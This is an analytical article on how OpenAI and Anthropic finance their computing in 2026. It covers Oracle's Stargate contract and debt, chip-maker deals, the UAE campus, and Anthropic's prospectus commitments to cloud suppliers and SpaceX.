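Abilene is the main achievement so far. Oracle said on November 20, 2026, that OpenAI had trained its Astra-6 model there. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* lists the campus as the largest project in the state's $89.5 billion of active data-centre construction. But Dubitsky's *AI Patient Zero* (2026) counts only one of Oracle's five flagship campuses as running, with about 8% of the planned capacity. Dubitsky is a fierce critic of Oracle's finances, but Oracle's own account of its progress also names only Abilene as in use.

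At Shackelford, Oracle expected to receive Nvidia's newest systems within weeks. The site will generate its own electricity. On November 19 the power company VoltaGrid got a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2.6 gigawatts, according to Thomas (2026), in the *Cleanview Newsletter*. Texas had just ended a two-month pause in such permits, and its governor-elect had campaigned on stopping them again. Oracle faces greater obstacles in New Mexico. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико* ("Oracle promised New Mexico 2 GW of renewable energy"), puts the cost of that site at $165 billion and reports protests and lawsuits over it. Oracle promised the state renewable energy but kept its plan to run the data centre on gas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips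 at the end of 2028, all owned by Oracle and used by OpenAI.

After the November elections, OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for 2027 capacity, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Stargate is therefore limited by more than money. In August, Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) reported the lease of SoftBank's 10-gigawatt campus, which is not yet a working data centre. The lease makes SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, its landlord as well.

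### Oracle's $300 billion contract

In September 2025 Oracle agreed to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI's total sales were running at a little over $40 billion a year in July 2026, by Parekh's account, and it had also promised large sums to Microsoft and Amazon. The contract was also large relative to Oracle's entire cloud infrastructure business, which took in $7.4 billion in the quarter to August 2026, or about $30 billion a year.

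Oracle mostly leases the data centres long-term from developers such as Crusoe and Vantage, which borrow money to build them. Oracle then pays for the chips and charges OpenAI for the computing as it becomes available. The developers' lenders care mainly about whether Oracle will pay the rent, and Oracle has an investment-grade credit rating, which means it seems unlikely to default. OpenAI has no comparable record, and Dubitsky says it is "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating".

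This requires heavy borrowing. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds about two weeks after signing the contract. *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that about seven weeks later it obtained $38 billion in loans for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin. Oracle's accounts for November 2025 list $100 billion of long-term borrowings, up from $85 billion six months earlier. Dubitsky puts the total debt a year later at $135 billion, with a further $300 billion in binding leases and equipment orders.

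In February 2026 Oracle said it would raise up to $50 billion in debt and shares and expected to sell no more bonds that year. It raised $30 billion within days. It then sold $20 billion of shares between June and August (Oracle, 2026). In November it raised another $20 billion, again partly in debt (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). This brought the year's total to at least $70 billion.

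In its November statement, Oracle said the OpenAI contract was fully funded. The funding includes vendor financing, which is credit from the companies that sell Oracle its equipment. Oracle also said it expected positive free cash flow, the cash left after investment, from the second half of its fiscal year ending in May 2028. That forecast presumably depends on OpenAI paying on time.

### How much of the backlog is OpenAI?

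Oracle has never published OpenAI's share of its backlog, which was $664 billion at the end of August 2026. A year earlier the backlog was $455 billion, and Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said that about $155 billion of it came from customers other than OpenAI, according to CBINEWS's *甲骨文自曝AI豪赌风险* (2026) ("Oracle reveals the risks of its AI gamble"). That leaves about $300 billion for OpenAI, or about 66%.

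If the contract has not changed and little of it has been delivered, OpenAI now accounts for about 45% of the larger backlog, which matches Dubitsky's estimate. Any new OpenAI orders would raise the figure. Microsoft's backlog may depend on OpenAI almost as much, but Microsoft has far larger profits from other products to fall back on.

Oracle's past sales show little of this risk. No customer made up 10% of its revenue in the year to May 2026, according to Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, a summary of Oracle's annual filing. Oracle's revenue that year was about $67 billion, so OpenAI can't have accounted for more than about $6.7 billion. The rating agency S&P, which Dubitsky quotes, thinks OpenAI could account for over a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028.

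Some bondholders who bought the $18 billion of notes are suing. They say Oracle hid its heavy dependence on OpenAI, and that it was already planning to borrow more when it told them it "may" take on more debt. On December 2, 2026, a New York judge let the case go ahead without deciding whether the claims were true. Ehsan points out that the exchange of documents before trial could make details of the OpenAI contract public. For now, outsiders can't tell whether the contract is strictly take-or-pay or lets OpenAI cut back.

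### If OpenAI pays late, or pays less

Late payment by OpenAI would mainly leave Oracle short of cash. If OpenAI owed $5 billion a month, the contract's average, and fell six months behind, Oracle would have to find $30 billion while it waited, more than it raised in November. It would still have to pay its rent and interest on time. Interest alone cost Oracle $1.4 billion in the quarter to August, 55% more than a year before.

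A permanent cut would be much worse. Dubitsky calculates that Oracle's build-out would fall about $172 billion short if all customers paid 75% of what they had promised, and $514 billion short if they paid 25%. These results imply that each percentage point of unpaid contracts costs Oracle nearly $7 billion, and that the plan only just breaks even if everyone pays in full. By the same arithmetic, if OpenAI makes up 45% of the backlog and pays half of what it promised, while everyone else pays in full, the shortfall would be roughly $150 billion.

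Oracle's option to stop building, or to rent the capacity to someone else, weakens this calculation. Oracle's chips were in use 97.9% of the time in the quarter to August, and it renewed or resold capacity at prices 20% above the old contracts, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. While demand is this strong, OpenAI has little to gain from threatening to leave. But OpenAI would be most likely to cut its payments if demand for AI had disappointed, and Oracle would then have trouble finding new tenants because other labs would also want less computing. Oracle warned investors in its annual filing that it might be unable to re-let capacity on acceptable terms, or at all, CBINEWS reports. Its leases also run much longer than its customers' contracts, so some of this risk remains even if OpenAI pays everything it owes.

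A default would also hurt OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips and could stop serving OpenAI if it did not pay, and OpenAI would struggle to replace several gigawatts of computing capacity quickly. Its other suppliers would probably ask for payment in advance. Because ending the deal would hurt both companies, I and most lenders would expect them to renegotiate long before a default.

Oracle's newer contracts protect it better. In June 2026, it reported that most of the recent growth in its backlog came from customers who paid for the chips in advance or supplied their own. The prepayments also make Oracle's cash flow look stronger. Dubitsky estimates that they provided nearly half of the record $23 billion in operating cash flow for the quarter to August. Without them, free cash flow would have been about minus $16 billion instead of minus $5 billion. The lower figure is too pessimistic if Oracle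 spent the prepayments on those same customers' chips, but the difference shows how much Oracle now relies on its customers for cash.

### Chip makers as shareholders, and the reverse

OpenAI also made agreements with four chip companies, two of which mixed supply with ownership:

| Supplier | Announced | Size | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | September 2025 | at least 10 GW | Nvidia to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI |
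| AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW | OpenAI to receive up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW | none announced |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | 0.75 GW | none announced at the time |

Nvidia's agreement was a letter of intent, which did not oblige it to invest. Nvidia planned to invest in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of its systems. It instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round of February 2026, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the following month that the $100 billion investment would probably not happen.

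In AMD's deal, by contrast, the supplier gives shares to the customer. AMD granted OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in this case 160 million shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it buys more chips and as AMD's share price rises, and the last stage requires a share price of $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. This is in effect a very large discount, paid for by AMD's other shareholders, who would own about a tenth less of the company. They may still gain if OpenAI's order establishes AMD as a real alternative to Nvidia.

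Broadcom is helping OpenAI develop and produce chips that OpenAI designs, with deliveries due to finish by the end of 2029. This could make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, though it would still need Broadcom and a manufacturer. Cerebras, a much smaller company, makes unusually large chips for fast responses. Press reports valued OpenAI's first order from Cerebras at more than $10 billion. Cerebras had relied heavily on one customer before, when G42 provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024.

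The sizes in the table shouldn't be added to Oracle's contract, because both can include the same capacity. For example, the same gigawatt in Texas can appear in OpenAI's plans, Oracle's backlog and Nvidia's expected sales.

### How the money goes round

Critics call some of these deals circular financing, because a supplier gives money to a customer who then spends it on the supplier's products. In a simplified example with invented sums, a lab wants one gigawatt, which costs $50 billion to build, including $35 billion for chips:

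1. The chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in the lab.
2. The lab pays that $10 billion to a cloud firm as an advance on its rent.
3. The cloud firm borrows another $40 billion and builds the data centre.
4. The chip maker receives $35 billion for the chips and reports it as sales.

The chip maker supplied $10 billion of the $35 billion itself. If the lab later fails, the chip maker's shares in it may be worthless, but the chip maker will still have $25 billion more than it put in, before the cost of making the chips. The cloud firm and its lenders will have spent $40 billion on a data centre without a tenant. The circular financing is therefore riskier for them than for the chip maker, although the chip maker would also lose future orders.

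Critics say such deals make demand look stronger than it is. Investors see $35 billion in sales and may value the chip maker more highly, which makes it easier for the chip maker to invest in the next lab. Altman gave the critics some support on October 31, 2026, when he told Samsung executives that "there has been double counting of demand" and that only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving major growth, according to a Korean newspaper that Dubitsky cites. It isn't clear whether he was referring to these deals.

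The demand appears real, because people are using the computing. Oracle's chips are almost fully occupied, OpenAI has tens of billions of dollars in sales, and in the example above outside lenders still have to believe in the project enough to provide most of the money. High chip use is weaker evidence that demand is large enough, since a chip counts as fully used whether the lab pays for it from sales or from its investors' money. The contracts depend on demand several times as large as today's, and OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone averages more per year than OpenAI was earning from all its customers in mid-2026.

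### Stargate UAE

In Abu Dhabi, the supplier is almost the state. G42, the company building the campus, and MGX, the fund that helped found Stargate, have the same chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the United States attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Stargate UAE, the part intended for OpenAI and its partners, is to take up 1 of the 5 gigawatts.

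*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, were complete by December 8, 2026. That capacity is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the whole campus, and a finished building may still lack some of its chips. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

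G42 needs Washington's permission to fill the buildings with advanced AI chips, because the United States controls their export. For more than a year it approved exports in limited amounts. In July 2026 it gave the UAE a more favourable export status (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*). G42 could now buy the most advanced processors without a limit, but had nine months to "become American", as *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* ("Trump unblocks chips for the Emirates despite the China risk") put it (Mattone, 2026). Critics feared that Chinese customers might end up renting the computing power.

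The war with Iran seems to have helped G42 get its chips. The approval came after the UAE had assisted the American military campaign, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade publication citing *The Wall Street Journal*. The war also showed the danger of building there. Amazon said in March that drones had damaged its data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. G42 still finished its first buildings in 2026, as planned.

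Both governments benefit from the arrangement. The Emirates get scarce chips, a large American customer and possibly a new export. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that Peng Xiao, who runs G42, wants the country to sell AI services abroad. Washington gets influence over how an ally uses the technology, as well as Emirati investment in American data centres, which the White House made part of the 2025 agreement. Its influence will probably weaken once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, but G42 will need American permission again for the next generation of chips.

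OpenAI gets computing power from the UAE, and perhaps capital. In November 2026 Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, including one with the state investor Mubadala, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gulf funds were then reportedly discussing a funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). A state that controls land, electricity and permits can also spare OpenAI the local opposition it has met in Texas and New Mexico. But the chips arrived because of a bargain between two governments, and OpenAI could have offered little to replace the UAE's military help.

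### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Shares linked to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, which gave some indication of which suppliers investors trusted least. By Ehsan's figures, Oracle's shares were 44% lower on December 2 than at the start of the year. Part of that fall came before the autumn. At the beginning of July, CBINEWS reported that the shares had fallen more than 40% within a month. Also in July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to the lowest investment grade.

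Oracle's debt prices are more informative than its share price, because a share can fall merely when investors expect less growth. Dubitsky reports that in November, insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 3% of the insured sum per year, up from less than 0.6% a year earlier. If lenders recovered 40% of their money after a default, 3% would imply a default risk of roughly 5% a year. The true risk is probably lower, since sellers of this insurance also want a profit. An $18 billion loan for the New Mexico site traded at 90 cents on the dollar.

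Oracle could still raise $20 billion that month, but its shareholders bore part of the cost. Oracle's *Fiscal Year 2026 Form 10-K Annual Report* (2026) lists 2.88 billion shares in June, and the market value that Ehsan reports for December implies about 3.12 billion. Each existing share represented about 8% less of the company after six months. Ehsan contrasts Oracle with Alphabet, which can pay for its data centres from an established business and sells to a wider range of customers. Nvidia is less exposed to missed rent payments than Oracle because it sells chips rather than renting them out, but vendor financing would give chip makers some of the same risk.

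There was no sign that OpenAI had failed to pay, so the sell-off did not show what would happen if it did. But OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money. It had reportedly sought at least $30 billion and closed a round of $11 billion on November 6, according to Dubitsky. The round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, up from $730 billion in February, while the share price of its most exposed supplier fell by almost half in the same year.

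## Anthropic's computing contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX

Outsiders know much more about Anthropic's computing contracts than about OpenAI's contract with Oracle, because Anthropic had to describe its contracts before it could sell shares to the public. They don't know what OpenAI would owe Oracle for computing it ordered but didn't use. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10.

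The filings show that Anthropic buys computing from several large suppliers that compete with one another, which should let it bargain hard with each of them. But it has promised them so much money that it could be unable to pay if its sales fall.

### What Anthropic has promised each supplier

| Supplier | Amount | Length | Main chips | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | multi-year | TPU | minimum due even if unused |
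| Amazon | at least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium | minimum due even if unused |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | multi-year | Nvidia | minimum due even if unused |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | Nvidia | either side can leave from spring 2027 |
| "Anthropic Direct" partners | $125.2bn | five years | TPU | fixed-term leases |

According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. The contracts are take-or-pay, but Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment. The amounts have been rising quickly. A draft of the prospectus that Parekh described on October 21 listed $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft.

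Amazon's contract averages $11 billion a year, based on the dates in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A statement from GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, about Anthropic's 2026 funding round mentions up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another 5 from Google and Broadcom. At Parekh's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, Amazon's share would cost $250 billion to build. Trainium systems may cost less, but presumably Amazon either expects Anthropic to order well above the minimum or will build less than 5 gigawatts.

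Anthropic also wants computing that doesn't come from its competitors' clouds. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, its partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips inside them (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It secures the buildings early and commits to particular chips later, when it knows better what it needs. Anthropic still owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about 3% of its revenue (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

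Other companies have to borrow to buy the chips that Anthropic leases. Forkast puts this debt at $71 billion. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged it through companies set up for the purpose, and Broadcom backs roughly $30 billion of it by guaranteeing part of the chips' future value. Forlini lists potential infrastructure financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Anthropic is using some of Google's and Amazon's money, and chips that Google designed, to reduce its dependence on the two companies.

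Anthropic's contracts with smaller suppliers also add up to a large sum. Parekh's breakdown lists up to $86 billion for the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the contract with Akamai, a company known for speeding up websites, at about $11.6 billion. Forkast also reports a six-year, $10 billion deal for a hydro-powered site in Norway.

### What the different totals count

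Between late October and mid-November, press reports put Anthropic's total commitments at anything from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Some of the difference comes from new contracts, but most of it comes from what each figure includes:

| Total | Date of filing | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| at least $475bn | October 26 | cloud computing from large and small suppliers |
| $542bn to $567bn | October 26 | $417bn of contracts that start in 2026 or 2027, and $125bn to $150bn for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
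| up to $750bn | October draft and October 26 | cloud computing, chip leases and up to $150bn of deals still in negotiation |
| $895.4bn | November 2 | signed purchases and leases, including leases that haven't started |
| $900.9bn | November 10 | the same, updated |

The lowest total includes money that Anthropic may not have to pay. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the total includes "at least" $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That figure is the sum of the October minimums for the three cloud providers and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. But $120.5 billion is the most SpaceX could receive, and either side can cancel most of it. Without SpaceX, the guaranteed amount in October was about $269 billion, the figure given in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

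Leases probably explain much of the jump from $475 billion to $895.4 billion. By June 30 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. If none of these also count as cloud purchases, they make up about three-quarters of the increase.

The November total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that don't fix an amount, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of the SpaceX contract may be missing as well. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts firm payments to longer-term suppliers at $45.8 billion of this and conditional payments at $4.3 billion. The remaining $20 billion or so is roughly what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it gave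 notice as soon as it could, so the total seems to exclude the part of the contract that either side can still cancel.

Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is conditional or can be terminated, which leaves about $682 billion. The conditions mostly concern the suppliers. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing, and $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its data centre.

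The payment dates are more useful than the totals for judging whether Anthropic can pay. Under the November 10 amendment, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion, about half the full commitment, by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Some of the electricity contracts run for 20 years and the chip leases for five, so Anthropic could still be paying for power at a site long after its first chips there are gone.

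### Running Claude on several kinds of chip

A trained model like Claude is a very large set of numbers, and any suitable AI chip can do arithmetic with them. But each kind of chip needs different low-level software to split up the arithmetic and move data between memory and processors. Engineers must write this software for Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's chips, adjust it for each new model, and check that Claude's answers are equally good on all three.

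Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on all three types of chip, which lets it match each job to the chip best suited to it. For example, *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) rates Trainium highly for answering many customers' requests at once, because that work depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Anthropic's prospectus also lists AMD's chips and describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to chips across the different clouds.

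This flexibility also helps Anthropic in negotiations. Only Amazon supplies Trainium, so it could impose worse terms on a lab tied to the chip. Anthropic can credibly threaten to put its next model on Google's TPUs instead, and it can threaten Google with a move to Trainium.

Anthropic describes the cost of its system only as "years of significant investment". Once the basic software exists, each further model takes much less work. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that moving a model to Trainium typically takes days, though it can take longer than moving it to Nvidia's chips. The system probably pays for itself easily. If it needs 500 engineers who cost $1 million a year each, the total is $500 million a year. Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026 cost nearly $40 billion at an annual rate, so the engineers would only have to lower the price of computing by a little over 1%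 to cover their cost.

Switching suppliers is harder than it looks from the software alone. If Anthropic moved all its work from Amazon to Google, it would still owe Amazon its contracted minimum. Threatening to leave helps Anthropic mainly when it is negotiating new or larger contracts, and its current one with Amazon runs until 2036. Google would also need spare capacity, but it is short of computing itself. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers also compete with it, so they may put their own needs first and can learn about its plans from its orders.

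Anthropic's position is still better than OpenAI's was in 2024, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to use any other supplier. Anthropic can buy additional computing from whichever company makes the best offer, and its new purchases have been much larger than its existing ones. In April 2026 it still called Amazon its primary cloud provider, but by November it had committed more to Google than to Amazon.

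### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns xAI, the lab that makes the chatbot Grok, and xAI's two very large data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX began renting capacity in them to Anthropic in May 2026. Under the original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount in May and June, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. According to the same passage, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, so Anthropic was renting from a direct competitor that was still using part of the site.

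Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. In June SpaceX described the capacity as about 325,000 Nvidia chips, which works out at a little over $5 per chip per hour. The companies have since enlarged the deal. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) ("Anthropic and SpaceX sign computing deal worth up to $84.5 billion, terminable on 90 days' notice") reported the next version from a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the June terms with those of October:

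| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25bn | about $3.1bn |
| Most that Anthropic would pay | about $45bn | $120.5bn |
| End date | May 2029 | during 2029 |
| Earliest notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest exit | November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

The last column has two dates because Anthropic now has two agreements, which become cancellable at different times. The full fee starts in December 2026. Even if both agreements ran until the end of May 2027, Anthropic would owe at most $18.6 billion for those six months, about 15% of the headline value. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, rightly treats the headline value of such a contract as a ceiling.

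Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, asked SpaceX why it hadn't published the agreements, the company replied that its business did not depend on them. It said it could easily rent the capacity to someone else during the shortage or use it for its own models.

A right to cancel helps whichever side has better alternatives at the time. Every few months, SpaceX can threaten to give notice to get a higher price during a shortage, and Anthropic can do the same to get a lower one during a glut. The contract therefore works more like a rental whose price either side can keep reopening than like a three-year purchase. Neither side has invested much in anything useful only with the other, because Anthropic already runs Claude on Nvidia's chips elsewhere and SpaceX has its own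 lab that can use the chips Anthropic rents.

Anthropic looks more exposed in early 2027, however, because SpaceX could give notice in January and take back part of its capacity in April. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional contracts after September 2027, which suggests that most of that capacity will arrive too late to fill the gap. Anthropic also depends on the goodwill of a competitor that could decide it wants the chips for its own next model, and Musk has criticised Claude in public, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes.

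SpaceX would lose a lot of money by doing this. One unnamed customer brought in about $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, and Bloomberg reported on October 29 that this customer was Anthropic. Anthropic reported spending $5.0 billion on short-term computing that quarter but didn't name the supplier. SpaceX's claim that it doesn't depend on the deal is less credible now than it was in June.

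Google has also agreed to rent computing from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, and it too can leave on 90 days' notice after 2026. Google has promised Anthropic more computing than any other supplier has, but it is renting from SpaceX because it doesn't have enough of its own, so Anthropic is less likely to be able to replace SpaceX's chips quickly by asking Google for more.

### Fixed computing, cancellable sales

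The larger contracts are risky because Anthropic has committed to spend much more than its customers have committed to spend with it. For example, a lab that owes $10 billion a year for computing and has sales of $20 billion has $10 billion left for staff, other costs and profit. If customers cut back and sales fall 40% to $12 billion, the lab has $2 billion left, which is 80% less. If it could have cut its computing in line with its sales, it would have had $6 billion left.

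Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract but not yet delivered, which was less than its second-quarter sales and about 4% of the minimum payments it now owes the three big cloud providers. Anthropic is offering customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would shift some of the risk to them.

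Anthropic's actual results have not yet resembled the bad year in the example. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, which came entirely from the first quarter. In the second quarter, revenue was $11.6 billion and computing cost $5.6 billion, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue. In the third, revenue rose to $17.0 billion and computing costs to $9.9 billion, or 58 cents per dollar. The second quarter's operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

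Much of the loss arose because Anthropic needed more chips than its long-term contracts had delivered. It rented some at short notice, which it says costs "significantly more". The loss also includes a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which used no cash. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

These results show why a lab might sign large contracts even though its customers can leave. A lab that orders too little computing has to buy extra chips at high prices or turn customers away, while one that orders too much pays for idle chips. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company handled this risk by planning around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth. Anthropic signed most of its contracts after that. Its non-cancellable computing commitments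 were $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, about a sixteenth of the total it reported eleven months later.

### Computing for research and for customers

Anthropic uses its chips both to answer customers' requests and to develop new models. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The research figure is probably too high, probably because it includes researchers' pay and other costs. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply total costs of about $6.4 billion in the first quarter. Even if all of that had gone on computing, adding the second quarter's $5.6 billion would give $12.0 billion for the half-year, slightly less than the $12.1 billion that Kahn's two figures add up to.

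If serving customers cost $2.4 billion over six months, it cost at most that much in the second quarter, when Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing. By a rough estimate, at least 57% of that spending must have gone elsewhere, mostly to research, though some of it may have served people who use Claude for free. In May, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that running the models cost roughly 35 cents per dollar of sales. At that rate, it would have cost about $4 billion in the second quarter, leaving much less for research. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence, but the gap is large enough that different definitions of "serving" probably explain part of it.

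If sales grow faster than Anthropic expected, it can move chips from research to serving customers, though this may delay its next model. This flexibility helps much less when sales fall, because Anthropic could use the idle chips for more research but would still owe the same amount for them.

### Can Anthropic pay?

Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, argues that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its commitments. The payment schedule supports this. Anthropic has to pay about $381 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. If it spends 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, as in the third quarter, it needs revenue of about $200 billion a year. At the second quarter's 48 cents, it needs nearly $245 billion.

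The third quarter's revenue comes to $68 billion at an annual rate, so sales would have to at least triple. This seems quite possible because Anthropic's quarterly revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, but growth has slowed, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

Anthropic has time to adjust if growth is slower than expected. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports $131 billion of cash on hand and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The cash alone would cover all the computing payments due in the year to September 2027 and leave $60 billion. Some of the conditional contracts may also fall through, which would lower Anthropic's computing costs but leave it with less computing to sell.

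The contracts bind Anthropic mainly from 2028 onwards. A sudden loss of customers in 2027 would hurt its profits, but it could still pay. Several years of slow growth would be much more dangerous, because the payments rise even if sales don't. In that case Anthropic would probably ask its suppliers for easier terms, and they would have reason to agree, since they or their partners will have borrowed heavily against its promise to pay. But Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic, and in return they could ask for exclusivity or a share of its revenue, terms like those Microsoft once got from OpenAI.

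### Sales through the suppliers' marketplaces

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers. Sales through their marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has therefore become more dependent on these companies for customers while spreading its computing among more suppliers.

龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* ("Anthropic's $2 trillion IPO exposes its own weak spot") cites a Reuters estimate of how much cloud providers keep from sales of Anthropic's products. In 2025, Amazon and Google sold about $2.16 billion of these products and kept about $351 million as a distribution fee, or 16 cents per dollar. If the fee rate stayed the same, the cloud providers would have kept about $1.25 billion in the first half of 2026.

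Amazon earns more than this fee. When a business buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic is the seller, but Amazon sends the bill and supplies the chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain that Amazon receives a charge for the computing and a share of the sale. They estimated Bedrock's operating margin at about 55% in early 2026 and thought that at least 80% of its customers used Anthropic's models. Amazon would lose a very profitable business if it drove Anthropic away.

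The arrangement also makes Anthropic's costs more flexible. Amazon takes the risk that customers won't buy, so Anthropic gets computing for these sales without a long contract, though at a higher price. When marketplace sales fall, some of Anthropic's costs should fall too, and the squeeze would be milder than in the invented example. But if this computing counts towards Anthropic's $110 billion minimum at Amazon, those costs stop falling once its use drops below the minimum.

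The fee has also led to a dispute over how much revenue Anthropic has. If a customer pays $100 through a marketplace and the cloud provider keeps $16, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and $16 of marketing costs. It says accounting rules require this because it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI told its investors and staff that the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. In 2025 the fees were only about $0.35 billion, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's claim is more plausible for 2026, when the fees may have passed $1 billion in the first six months.

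The cloud providers' greatest source of power over these sales may be the information and cash that pass through them. Anthropic warns that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how much computing they provide and how hard they promote Claude. They also collect customers' payments. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and 60% of that was due through Amazon and Google.

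## Anthropic's stock market listing: who owns the company and who controls it

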